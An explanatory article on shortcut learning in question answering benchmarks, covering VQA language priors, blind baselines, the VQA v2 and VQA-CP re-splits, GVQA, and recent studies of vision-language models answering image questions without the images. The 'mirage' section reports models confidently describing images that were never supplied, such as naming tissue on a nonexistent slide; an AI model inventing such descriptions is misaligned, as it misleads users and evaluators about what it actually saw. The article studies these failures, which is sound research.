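# Shortcut learning in visual question answering, reading comprehension and question answering datasets

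## What counts as a shortcut in a question answering dataset?

Question answering datasets are collections of questions with known answers, which researchers use to train AI models and measure how well they perform. The questions may concern a photograph, a passage of text or a table. Shortcut learning occurs when a model scores well on such a dataset by exploiting some regularity in it, without doing the task the dataset's builders intended.

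A simple example comes from visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a question in ordinary language about an image. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, studied one of the most widely used datasets for this task, also called VQA. They found that "tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", so a program that always gives that answer gets 41% of them right without using the image. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, ran a program of this kind as a baseline. It groups questions by their opening words, or question type, and always returns the most common training answer for that type.

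The method does far better on questions with certain openings. Always answering "yes" to questions that begin "Do you see a" scores 87%, Goyal and colleagues report. This is partly because the people who wrote the questions could see the photograph, and people seldom ask about an object, such as a clock tower, that isn't in it.

### Decision rules and test sets

The usual definition of a shortcut comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which treats any trained model as a decision rule, a mapping from inputs to outputs, and classifies rules by which data they work on. Many rules fail even on the training examples. Others fit the training examples but fail on new examples of the same sort. This is overfitting, and the extreme case is a model that has memorised its training set. A shortcut is a rule that also works on new examples of the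 same sort but fails when the data differ systematically from the training data. The intended rule works in all of these settings.

A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on a dataset's usual test set but fails where the intended rule would still work. The usual test set is a same-distribution test set, meaning that its examples are new but of the same kind as the training examples. Researchers usually create one by splitting a dataset at random, so regularities in the training data also appear in the test set. In a shifted test set, someone has removed or reversed such a regularity, so a rule that relies on it can fail.

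Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small neural network learned to sort these images and did very well on new ones with the same layout. When the shapes appeared in other positions, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned only where the shapes were. A third rule, counting white pixels, would also have worked, because the moons were smaller than the stars. The table shows how well each rule works.

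| Decision rule | Training images | New images, same layout | Positions changed | Sizes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any white pixel means "star" | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Recall the memorised training images | works | fails | fails | fails |
| Go by position | works | works | fails | works |
| Count white pixels | works | works | works | fails |
| Go by shape | works | works | works | works |

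The last three rules are indistinguishable on the first two sets of images, and collecting more images would not help. Two rules that give the same output for every image the sampling procedure can produce will have the same accuracy however many images are sampled. The training data cannot separate them either, since nothing in the data favours shape over position. The table also shows that a shifted test set exposes only the shortcut that its shift breaks. For example, a network that counts pixels would still do very well on the test with changed positions.

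In real question answering, the rules are rarely right all the time. "Tennis" is wrong for 59% of the "What sport is" questions, so a perfect model would outscore one that always says "tennis". But a partly competent model that uses the rule can score as well as a more competent one that doesn't. Suppose one model recognises the sport in half of the photographs, whatever the sport, and says "tennis" for the rest. It scores 50 + 0.5 × 41 = 70.5%. A second model recognises the sport in 70.5% of the photographs and gets the rest wrong. Both models score the same on a same-distribution test set, though the second is much better at recognising sports. On a shifted test set where "tennis" is right for only 1% of the questions, the first model drops to 50.5% and the second stays at 70.5%.

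In the original VQA data, "tennis" is the most common answer to "what sport" questions in both the training and validation sets. Agrawal and colleagues re-split the same data so that the most common answer is "tennis" in the training set but "skiing" in the test set. The new test set is therefore a shifted test set.

To call a rule a shortcut, we have to know which rule was intended, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that this is "in the eye of the beholder". For question answering, we can learn a good deal about the intended rule from the dataset builders' instructions. In *VQA*, which introduced the dataset of that name, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) told their question writers to ask only questions that a person needs the image to answer. In *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables*, Pasupat and Liang (2015) required that a person be able to answer each question from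 the table alone.

Answering a question without reading the passage is not always clearly a shortcut. *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2019) points out that MCScript, a dataset of passages about everyday activities, deliberately includes many questions that require common sense. A model that answers some of these without the passage may be doing part of what the dataset's builders wanted.

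*A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2022) uses "shortcut" for a statistical correlation in the data. Geirhos and colleagues use it for the rule that exploits the correlation, and call the correlation itself a shortcut opportunity. Their distinction seems worth keeping, since a dataset may contain an opportunity that a particular model never exploits.

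### Four kinds of question

The 2015 VQA dataset has three questions for each of its 204,721 photographs. One question, about a picture of a pizza, is "How many slices of pizza are there?" In the standard version of the task, the model receives the photograph and the question, with no list of options, and must produce an answer, normally a single word or number.

In multiple-choice reading comprehension, a model has to choose the right answer to a question about a passage; the wrong options are called distractors. Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017) built *RACE* from nearly 98,000 such questions, taken from English exams for Chinese school students, partly because they thought word search and matching could solve too many of the questions in earlier datasets. In one passage, set when the receiver of a letter paid the postage, a village girl looks at an envelope, tells the mailman that she has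 no money, and hands it back. A gentleman pays for her, and she then explains that she had already learned from signs on the envelope that her future husband was well and had found work. The correct answer to why she handed the letter back is "she had already known what was written in the letter". One distractor, "she had no money to pay the postage", closely echoes what she says in the passage, so a model that only looks for matching words could easily choose it.

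In span extraction, a system answers a question by marking a stretch of words in a given passage. The standard dataset is SQuAD (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which contains more than 100,000 questions that paid online workers wrote about Wikipedia articles. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is the word "gravity", in a sentence about water vapour that "falls under gravity".

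Pasupat and Liang collected 22,033 questions about 2,108 Wikipedia tables. One table lists the Summer Olympics by year, city, country and number of nations, and the question is "Greece held its last Summer Olympics in which year?" A correct procedure keeps the rows for Greece and returns the year in the last one, 2004. The paper also shows an incorrect procedure that ignores Greece and returns the year in the last row of the whole table, 2012. If Greece had hosted the last Games in the table, both procedures would have returned the same year, and a grader who checked only the answer would have marked the incorrect procedure correct.

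### How the answers earn their scores

People often disagree about a photograph, so Agrawal and colleagues, in the dataset paper of 2015, gathered ten human answers to each question. An answer that *n* people gave earns

accuracy = min(*n* / 3, 1).

A machine's score for an answer is the average of ten calculations, each leaving out a different person's answer. An answer that matches one person's scores 30%, two people's 60%, three people's 90%, and four or more people's 100%. The match must be exact, apart from capitals, punctuation, articles and the spelling of numbers, so "happy" scores nothing if everybody wrote "joyful". Humans who can see the photograph score 83.30% by this measure, so that is a more sensible ceiling than 100%.

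VQA has no natural chance level. Answering "yes" to every question in the dataset scores 29.66%. On the yes/no questions alone it scores 70.81%, even though "yes" makes up only 58.83% of the answers to those questions. The scoring rule probably accounts for part of that gap, because if six people say "no" and four say "yes", both answers get full marks. Any claim about how much better than guessing a model does therefore needs to state which baseline it uses.

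Multiple-choice questions are easier to evaluate because the score is the percentage of questions for which the model picks the correct option, and chance is one divided by the number of options. In the datasets that Si and colleagues used, chance is 25% with four options, 33.3% with three and 50% with two. Questions about tables are also scored by accuracy, but they have no options, so there is no comparable chance level.

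For spans, exact match would be harsh, because two sensible readers may mark slightly different stretches of text. Rajpurkar and colleagues therefore report a second score, F1, which gives credit for overlap. Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the human answer, recall is the share of the human answer's words that appear in the model's, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

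In one of the SQuAD paper's examples of human disagreement, one answer is "monsoon trough" and the other is "movement of the monsoon trough". If a model gives the shorter answer and the human gave the longer one, precision is 1 and recall is 2/4 (the score ignores "the"), so F1 is 0.67, while the exact match score is zero. When a question has several human answers, the highest F1 counts, and the final score is the average over all questions. On SQuAD, random guessing gets an F1 of about 4%, and humans get 86.8%.

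### How much accuracy survives

Many tests for shortcuts compare a model that has the full input with one that lacks part of it, say the passage. The raw scores can mislead here, because some of the accuracy in both comes from luck. A better measure is the share of above-chance accuracy kept:

share kept = (partial score − chance) / (full score − chance).

Suppose a model scores 70% on four-option questions with the passage and 55% without it. Without the passage, it keeps 55/70, or 79%, of its raw score. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores lowers that share to (55 − 25) / (70 − 25) = 30/45, or 67%. The correction matters more when there are fewer options. On two-option questions, where chance is 50%, the same scores give 5/20, or 25%.

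A share of 67% does not mean that the model with the full input uses a shortcut on 67% of the questions, since the two models may answer different questions correctly. When the full-input score is close to chance, a difference of a point or two also changes the share greatly.

### Three kinds of test

Researchers who suspect a shortcut can withhold part of the input during training, testing or both, and see how much accuracy remains. They can change the patterns in the data so that a rule that worked in training no longer works in testing. They can also alter the wording of a question, passage or option and check whether the model's output changes when it should and not otherwise.

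Together, three studies apply these tests to all four kinds of question. Agrawal and colleagues (2017) trained and tested VQA models on data in which the usual answers to each question type differ between training and testing. Si and colleagues tested BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, on multiple-choice reading comprehension with scrambled words, missing passages and missing questions. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) examined one model each for images, tables and passages. They chose which words of a question to change by using attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output.

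## How well can visual questions be answered without the image?

A blind model answers visual questions without receiving the image. VQA researchers have trained blind models as baselines from the start, and the scores were high. Agrawal and colleagues (2017) reported scores on the validation questions of the original dataset, now known as VQA v1. Returning the most common training answer for each question type scores 35.13%, and a blind neural network that reads the whole question scores 48.23%. Stacked Attention Networks (SAN), a widely used model that did receive the image, scores 55.86%. Goyal and colleagues report that answering "yes" to every one of these questions scores 27.38%.

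The question-only network processes the question word by word, encodes it as a list of numbers, and uses them to compute a probability for each of the 1,000 most common training answers. It can learn much finer patterns than a rule based on question types. Goyal and colleagues found that the answer is "yes" for 98% of questions that begin "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those that begin "Is the man standing". Such patterns make up the dataset's language prior, which is how often each answer occurs with a given question wording, regardless of the image.

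The question-only network achieves 73% of SAN's improvement over a baseline that always answers "yes": (48.23 − 27.38) / (55.86 − 27.38). The results differ greatly between kinds of answer, which the overall figure doesn't show. The table gives Agrawal and colleagues' results for VQA v1 and its successor, VQA v2. MCB (Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling) won the 2016 VQA competition.

| Dataset | Model | Yes/no | Number | Other | All |
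|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v1 | Question only | 79.05 | 33.70 | 28.81 | 48.23 |
| VQA v1 | SAN, with image | 78.54 | 33.46 | 44.51 | 55.86 |
| VQA v1 | MCB, with image | 81.62 | 34.56 | 52.16 | 60.97 |
| VQA v2 | Question only | 67.95 | 30.97 | 27.20 | 43.01 |
| VQA v2 | SAN, with image | 68.89 | 34.55 | 43.80 | 52.02 |
| VQA v2 | MCB, with image | 77.91 | 37.47 | 51.76 | 59.71 |

SAN was given the image but did no better than the blind network on the yes/no and number questions of VQA v1. All of its advantage came from the remaining questions, such as those about colours and objects. Even MCB gained less than three points on yes/no questions. So the yes/no score on VQA v1 could not show whether a model used the image.

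### Two similar images for each question

Goyal and colleagues built VQA v2 to make answers depend more on the image. For each question, they looked for a second photograph, similar to the first, for which the same question has a different answer. If they had only balanced the answers across the whole dataset, a network could still have exploited the link between "Is there a clock" and "yes".

*Yin and Yang* (2015) had already paired clip-art scenes that gave opposite answers to the same yes/no question. Workers made the second scene by editing the first until the answer changed. A model that sees only the question must give both scenes the same answer, so it never gets a whole pair right. Photographs are harder to edit, so Goyal and colleagues used an image-recognition network to find the 24 photographs most similar to the original, then asked a worker to pick one for which the question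 still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new photograph.

The pairing is incomplete because workers found no suitable photograph among the 24 for 22% of the questions, often because the object was small or the required answer was rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow. In about 9% of the pairs, the new image had the same answer as the old one. Out of 100 questions, then, about 22 keep a single image, 71 get two images with different answers, and 7 get two images with the same answer, which makes 178 items. A blind model could get at most 22 + 71 + 14 = 107 of them right, or 60%, if we ignore partial credit.

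The actual question-only score fell from about 48% to 43.01%. The drop is smaller than one might expect from a dataset designed to defeat blind models because an answer that is wrong for the first image of a pair can be right for the second. The change is clearer in MCB's lead over the blind network on yes/no questions, which grew from 2.6 points on VQA v1 to 10 points on VQA v2. The yes/no score now partly reflects whether a model uses the image.

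Goyal and colleagues also used a stricter measure, counting how often a model answered both halves of a pair correctly. Hierarchical Co-attention, another model that receives the image, did so for 13.5% of pairs when trained on VQA v1, and it gave the same answer to both images for 59.9% of pairs. When trained on VQA v2, it answered both halves correctly for 17.7% of pairs and gave the same answer for 49.4%. The model still failed to tell many of the images apart, though part of the difficulty is visual, since the two photographs are similar by design.

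VQA v2 weakened the language prior, but some of it remained in both the training and test data, so a model could still raise its test score by learning it. Agrawal and colleagues therefore re-split the data.

### Vision-language models with no image

Researchers now mostly test vision-language models, large pretrained models that take images and text and produce text. These models have learned from far more text than any VQA dataset contains, so they may be able to answer a question about an image from general knowledge. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave only the text of 23,250 questions from 18 visual benchmarks to five models from different companies, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and sampled eight responses per question from each model. Average accuracy was highest on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, at 66.7%.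 On MMMU, which covers college-level subjects, it was 51.2%. Neither figure is corrected for guessing.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models: GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). It used three general benchmarks (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three biomedical ones: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medical examinations). The models received exactly the same prompt with and without the images. Averaged across benchmarks, each model's accuracy without images was 70–80% of its accuracy with them. Averaged across models, the ratio ranged from 60% to 99% depending on the benchmark, with the medical ones towards the top.

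This ratio includes lucky guesses, which matter most on VQA-RAD, where every test question is yes/no. For three of the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues also report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images. These counts allow a correction for chance, assumed to be 25% for MMMU-Pro and 20% for the other two, based on the number of options the paper describes.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Ratio | Above-chance accuracy kept |
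|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
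| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

Without the images, models keep between a quarter and two thirds of their above-chance accuracy. That is a lot for benchmarks meant to measure visual understanding, but well below what the headline ratios suggest. Asadi and colleagues also claim that accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them in every case they tested, but their own counts for Gemini-3-Pro don't fit this. On MicroVQA, the model scores 32% without images and gains about 37 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scores 38% without images and gains 40 points.

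Gemini-3-Pro scores highest of the three models with images and lowest without them on all three benchmarks. It may score lower without images because it depends less on the text or because it declined to answer more often, but it isn't possible to tell which from the counts.

### Leaving the image out or asking for a guess

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images and gave them to models without supplying the images or mentioning that they were missing. They used GPT-5 to judge the responses. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. When asked to identify the tissue on a nonexistent slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, both with convincing anatomical detail. The paper calls this behaviour a mirage. A detailed description of an image is therefore poor evidence that a model used one, even when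 its answer is correct.

The wording of a blind test also affects the score. Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA without the images. They either omitted the image silently or added an instruction in which they told the model that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and reasons. Accuracy was lower with the added instruction on all three benchmarks. Of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, GPT-5.1 did better with silent omission in 23, worse in 5 and equally well in 2.

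Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model reasons cautiously from the question when asked to guess, but also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it proceeds as if the image were there. In support, they found that naming the dataset in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's blind accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. But the instruction to guess also asked for a written justification, so the two conditions differ in more than whether the model was told the image was missing. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism. Whatever the mechanism, asking for a guess can underestimate how many questions a model will answer correctly without the image.

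In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for a mechanism behind mirages in two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They labelled a response given with the image as a likely mirage if the model gave the same answer, in similar words, without it. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict this label from the model's internal activations. To stop the probes from relying on a question's topic, they paired responses to slightly reworded versions of one question about one image, only one of which had the mirage label. Linear probes on the models' main internal stream reached 57–75% accuracy on balanced test sets, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the responses reached 45–67%.

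Probes trained on the difference between the activations with and without the image did much better, reaching 97% in one case. This is less impressive than it sounds because the label already depends on how similar the two responses are, so a measure of how much the image changes the activations should predict it well.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages come in two forms. In one, the question's wording is enough for the model to choose an answer. In the other, the model forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answers from that. Their evidence is indirect. The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, whose short questions contain few clues to the answer. For Ovis2.5-2B, the right answer was on average less probable given the text of a VQA-RAD question than given only "What is the answer?", but more probable given the text of an MMMU-Pro or MedXpertQA question. They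 present the two forms as a hypothesis because they did not intervene on the activations to see whether the answers changed. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) also notes this, and adds a condition that *Mirage Probes* lacks, in which the model receives a wrong image instead of none.

### Knowledge and dataset statistics

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of shortcut that can produce a high blind score, though the score alone doesn't show which kind a model used. A knowledge-based shortcut uses something the model learned in pretraining. For example, a model can estimate the height of a refrigerator without seeing the video because refrigerators are usually about the same height. A statistical shortcut uses a regularity in the benchmark's own questions and answers. On VSI-Bench, a benchmark of questions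 about videos of indoor scenes, "2" is the answer to more than half of the counting questions. On CV-Bench, which uses still images, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of 42. A model could learn these CV-Bench patterns only from the benchmark or from data made in the same way.

An ordinary blind test mixes the two sources together. Brown and colleagues separate them with a procedure that needs only the text of the test set:

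1. Divide the test questions at random into five parts.
2. Train a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and correct answers of four parts, without images.
3. Score the model on the fifth part. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability it gives the correct option. For a numerical question, the score depends on how close its answer is.
4. Repeat until each part has been the fifth part once, so that every question has a score from a model that did not train on it.
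5. Subtract the score that the same model gets with no training on the benchmark.

Qwen2-7B's score before training reflects what it could already answer. The gain from training estimates what a model can learn from the other test questions. For comparison, Brown and colleagues measured GPT-4o's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions without images, though with a different scoring rule.

| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B, untrained | After training on the other parts | Gain | GPT-4o without images |
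|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | not given |

VSI-Bench and MMMU show nearly opposite patterns. On VSI-Bench, Qwen2-7B starts low but gains 17.9 points from training, so the benchmark's text contains a good deal that a model can learn. On MMMU, training makes almost no difference, yet GPT-4o gets 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions right without the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's blind success on MMMU comes mostly from pretraining. They also found that blind scores on MMMU rise with the size of the language model inside a vision-language model, while those on VSI-Bench stay flat. MMStar is a useful comparison because its builders selected questions that need the image. Qwen2-7B's untrained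 score on MMStar is about the same as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, but training adds only 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions, a difference that a blind test without training would have missed.

The result for MMMU depends on the scoring. If a question counts as right when the correct option is the most probable, the gain is 5.4 points instead of −0.7. A stronger model might also find regularities that Qwen2-7B missed, so a small gain is only a lower bound. "Pretraining" also covers more than general knowledge. MMMU is public, so GPT-4o may have been trained on some of its questions and answers, which this procedure can't detect.

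The two sources also overlap. The dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm in their longest dimension, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm. A model could learn this from the other test questions or already know it from pretraining. Subtracting the untrained score counts it as statistical only if Qwen2-7B couldn't produce the figure before training. Training may also teach the model to use knowledge it already had, or to answer in the right format. On CV-Bench, many of the untrained model's answers did not begin with an option letter. Brown and colleagues gave these answers the credit expected from guessing. If they had marked them wrong, the gain would have been 18.4 points instead of 13.1.

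A model can benefit from a statistical shortcut without training on the test set. Brown and colleagues trained the vision-language model LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions made from VSI-Bench's templates but about other scenes. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video (from 36.7 to 57.1) and by 18.8 points without it (from 25.9 to 44.7). Someone who saw only the scores with the video might have concluded that the model had become much better at understanding space.

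Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B, on ReXVQA, a dataset of about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. They used 100,000 of the public training questions and left out the images. On the held-out test set, the model beat every frontier vision-language model in the comparison, and it beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its pretraining data is unlikely to have included the questions. The model seems to have relied largely on a statistical shortcut that it learned from the training questions and that also worked on the test questions, which were made in the same way. It had 100,000 examples of how ReXVQA's questions and answers are written, and the radiologists had no comparable training, so the result doesn't show that the model knows more medicine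 than a radiologist or that looking at X-rays is useless.

### Removing questions that don't need the image

Yuan and colleagues removed every question on which their five models averaged above 50% without the image, or above 80% for yes/no questions. This cut 9,465 of the 23,250 questions (40.7%). They then removed questions that nearly every model got right with the image, and questions with faulty answers or scoring. After both steps, the average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, but their order hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.98). Easy and text-answerable questions had apparently raised all the scores with little effect on the models' ranking.

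Asadi and colleagues used a stricter rule, removing a question if any of GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro had answered it correctly without the image. This left only 428 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, 514 of the 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of the 1,042 in MicroVQA. With those questions removed, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 76.0% to 67.1% on MMMU-Pro, from 65.5% to 41.1% on MedXpertQA-MM and from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA.

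This rule removes many questions only because a model guessed correctly. If three models guessed independently on five-option questions, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of them. Real models tend to make the same guesses, so the true figure is probably lower, but a sizeable part of the 74–77% removed could still be good visual questions. The fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret. An easy question is more likely to be answered correctly both with and without the image, so removing the questions that models answered without it leaves a harder set, even if the models use the images properly. GPT-5.1's 15.4% on MicroVQA is below the 20% expected from guessing, which could happen if the wording of the remaining questions suggests wrong options and the model still relies on it when it has the image.

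After filtering, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places in the rankings on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that blind answering had inflated the original rankings. But the gap after filtering was about two points or less on roughly 500 questions or fewer, which is too small to tell which model is better.

Brown and colleagues' pruning of VSI-Bench has a better control. They wrote filters by hand for each question type, using only statistics of the answers, such as how close an object's size is to the average for its category. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%. For LLaVA-Video-7B trained on similar questions, pruning lowered the blind score from 44.7 to 32.0 and the score with video from 57.1 to 48.7, which widened the gap from 12.4 to 16.7 points. When they instead removed 54% of the questions at random, the gap averaged 12.4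 over ten trials, so the widening came from which questions they removed, not how many. For Cambrian-S, a model built for spatial reasoning, pruning widened the gap from 19.2 to 26.0 points, compared with 19.4 after random removal.

Those two models started with the highest blind scores. Among the other five models that Brown and colleagues tested, the gap grew by 2.2 points for one and by less than a point, or not at all, for the rest. An automated version of the pruning removed the same share of questions, chosen by how predictable they were within each question type. It produced gaps of 14.1 to 14.7 points for LLaVA-Video-7B, larger than with random removal but smaller than with the hand-written filters.

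Pruning also changed the benchmark's mix of questions. It removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so Brown and colleagues offer the pruned version as a separate test rather than a replacement. They did not repeat the five-part procedure on the pruned version, so some learnable patterns may remain, and the pruning may have created new ones.

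They also tried automated pruning on MMMU, where they expected little effect because training on the benchmark's text had improved Qwen2-7B so little. Of the 900 questions, they removed the 100 with the largest gains from training. The gap for another model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 from 1,000 random removals of the same size. This is weak evidence, because the same model's gap barely changed on the pruned VSI-Bench either.

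## What happens to visual question answering when the usual answers change?

Agrawal and colleagues re-split the two VQA datasets and called the new versions VQA-CP, for "changing priors". Every model they tried scored at least 23 points lower on the new versions than on the originals.

### Keeping groups of questions together

The answers to the official VQA test questions aren't public, so Agrawal and colleagues pooled the training and validation questions and divided them again:

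1. Put questions with the same question type and the same answer into one group. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong together if both answers are "white". If the dog is black, its question belongs to another group.
2. Go through the groups in turn, adding each to the test set unless it is already in the training set.
3. After each addition, list the words in the test groups' question types and answers that the training set doesn't contain yet. Add to the training set the unassigned group that covers the most of them.
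4. Stop when the test set holds about a third of the data, and put the remaining groups in the training set.

The procedure never splits a group between the training and test sets, so if "white" is an answer to "What color is the" questions in training, it shouldn't be the answer to any of them in the test set. In VQA-CP v2, "white" and "black" are common training answers to questions that begin "What color", while the most common test answer is "red".

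Because of step 3, a model still learns the words it will need. A colour missing from the training answers to one question type can appear in the answers to another, such as "What color are the". In VQA-CP v2, the training questions contain 99% of the words in the test questions, not counting words like "is" and "the", and the 1,000 most common training answers cover 96% of the test answers. Unfamiliar words can therefore explain few of the failures, and unfamiliar kinds of image can't explain many either, since both sets use the same pool of photographs.

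The separation isn't perfect because people often disagreed about the answer. A program that always gives the most common training answer for the question type should score zero, but it scores 8.76% on VQA-CP v2. The table gives the overall scores. Neural Module Networks (NMN) build a network for each question from small modules, such as one that finds dogs and one that counts them.

| Model | VQA v1 | VQA-CP v1 | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
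|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for the question type | 35.13 | 8.39 | 32.06 | 8.76 |
| Question only | 48.23 | 20.16 | 43.01 | 15.95 |
| Simple baseline with image | 54.40 | 23.51 | 51.61 | 19.73 |
| NMN | 54.83 | 29.64 | 51.62 | 27.47 |
| SAN | 55.86 | 26.88 | 52.02 | 24.96 |
| MCB | 60.97 | 34.39 | 59.71 | 36.33 |

SAN scores slightly higher than NMN on both original datasets but two to three points lower on both VQA-CP versions. Someone who chose the model with the higher score on the original data would have picked the one that does worse when the usual answers change.

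The drop in accuracy also varies by type of answer. On v2, SAN's yes/no score drops from 68.89% to 38.35% and MCB's from 77.91% to 41.01%. Both do worse than random guessing because they learned which answer was usual for each kind of question, and that answer is now usually wrong. MCB's drop is much smaller on questions that are neither yes/no nor about numbers, from 51.76% to 40.57%, while SAN's score on them falls from 43.80% to 21.74%.

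### A model with separate parts for looking and answering

Agrawal and colleagues also built a model, Grounded Visual Question Answering (GVQA), that they hoped would withstand the change. They reasoned that a question indicates both what to look for in the image and what sort of answer would make sense. Most models learn both in a single network, which makes it easy to answer "white" to a "What color" question without using the image. GVQA handles the two in separate parts.

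A question classifier first decides whether the question is a yes/no question, and it is right more than 99% of the time. If the question is something else, such as "What color is the dog?", three more parts come into play:

- The visual concept classifier looks at the image. A simple rule first strips the question type from the question, so this part receives only what is left, here the word "dog". It uses SAN's attention mechanism to find the relevant region, and about 2,000 small classifiers then judge whether concepts such as "black" or "furry" apply to it.
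- The answer cluster predictor reads the whole question but doesn't receive the image. It picks one of 50 clusters of similar answers, such as colours.
- The answer predictor combines the two outputs. If the recognised concepts are "black", "dog" and "furry" and the cluster is colours, it should answer "black".

For a yes/no question such as "Is the person wearing shorts?", a concept extractor uses a standard program that labels parts of speech to pick out the word to check, "shorts". A visual verifier then compares that word with the concepts recognised in the image and answers "yes" or "no".

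The visual concept classifier can't learn that "white" goes with "What color is the", because it never receives those words. The answer predictor could still learn that white is the most likely colour, since it trains on the same answers as any other model.

| Dataset | Model | Yes/no | Number | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP v2 | SAN | 38.35 | 11.14 | 21.74 | 24.96 |
| VQA-CP v2 | GVQA | 57.99 | 13.68 | 22.14 | 31.30 |
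| VQA v2 | SAN | 68.89 | 34.55 | 43.80 | 52.02 |
| VQA v2 | GVQA | 72.03 | 31.17 | 34.65 | 48.24 |

GVQA beats SAN by 6.34 points on VQA-CP v2, and nearly all of that advantage comes from yes/no questions. The advantage held across four versions of VQA-CP v2 made with different random seeds, ranging from 4.8 to 11.1 points and averaging 7.14.

Agrawal and colleagues then replaced GVQA's parts one at a time on VQA-CP v1. When an ordinary trained network replaced the concept extractor, the yes/no score fell from 64.72% to 35.96%, about the same as SAN's 35.34%. The gain on yes/no questions therefore depends heavily on the extractor's hand-written rule about which word to check. Replacing the answer cluster predictor in the same way barely changed the score.

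On the "other" questions, GVQA hardly improves on SAN. One likely reason is that its answer cluster predictor chooses the right cluster for only 51% of the VQA-CP v2 questions it handles, and for 39% of those whose answer is an object. MCB, which has no such predictor, scores 40.57% on the "other" questions, nearly twice GVQA's score.

On the original VQA v2, GVQA scores 3.78 points below SAN. It does better on yes/no questions but loses 9 points on the "other" questions, where relying on the prior still helps. Agrawal and colleagues point out that on v1, GVQA's gain when the usual answers change (12.35 points) is much larger than its loss when they don't (4.74). They expect models like GVQA to catch up as computer vision improves.

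### Does a fall in accuracy mean that the model ignores the image?

Agrawal and colleagues write that models rely on language priors "to the point of ignoring the image". A large fall in accuracy on VQA-CP is not enough to confirm this, as a small worked example shows.

Suppose every object in a set of photographs is white or black, and 80% are white. A model contains a colour detector that is right 75% of the time, whichever colour the object is. When the detector reports black, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the object is white after all:

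P(white | detector reports black) = (0.8 × 0.25) / (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75) = 0.20 / 0.35 = 57%.

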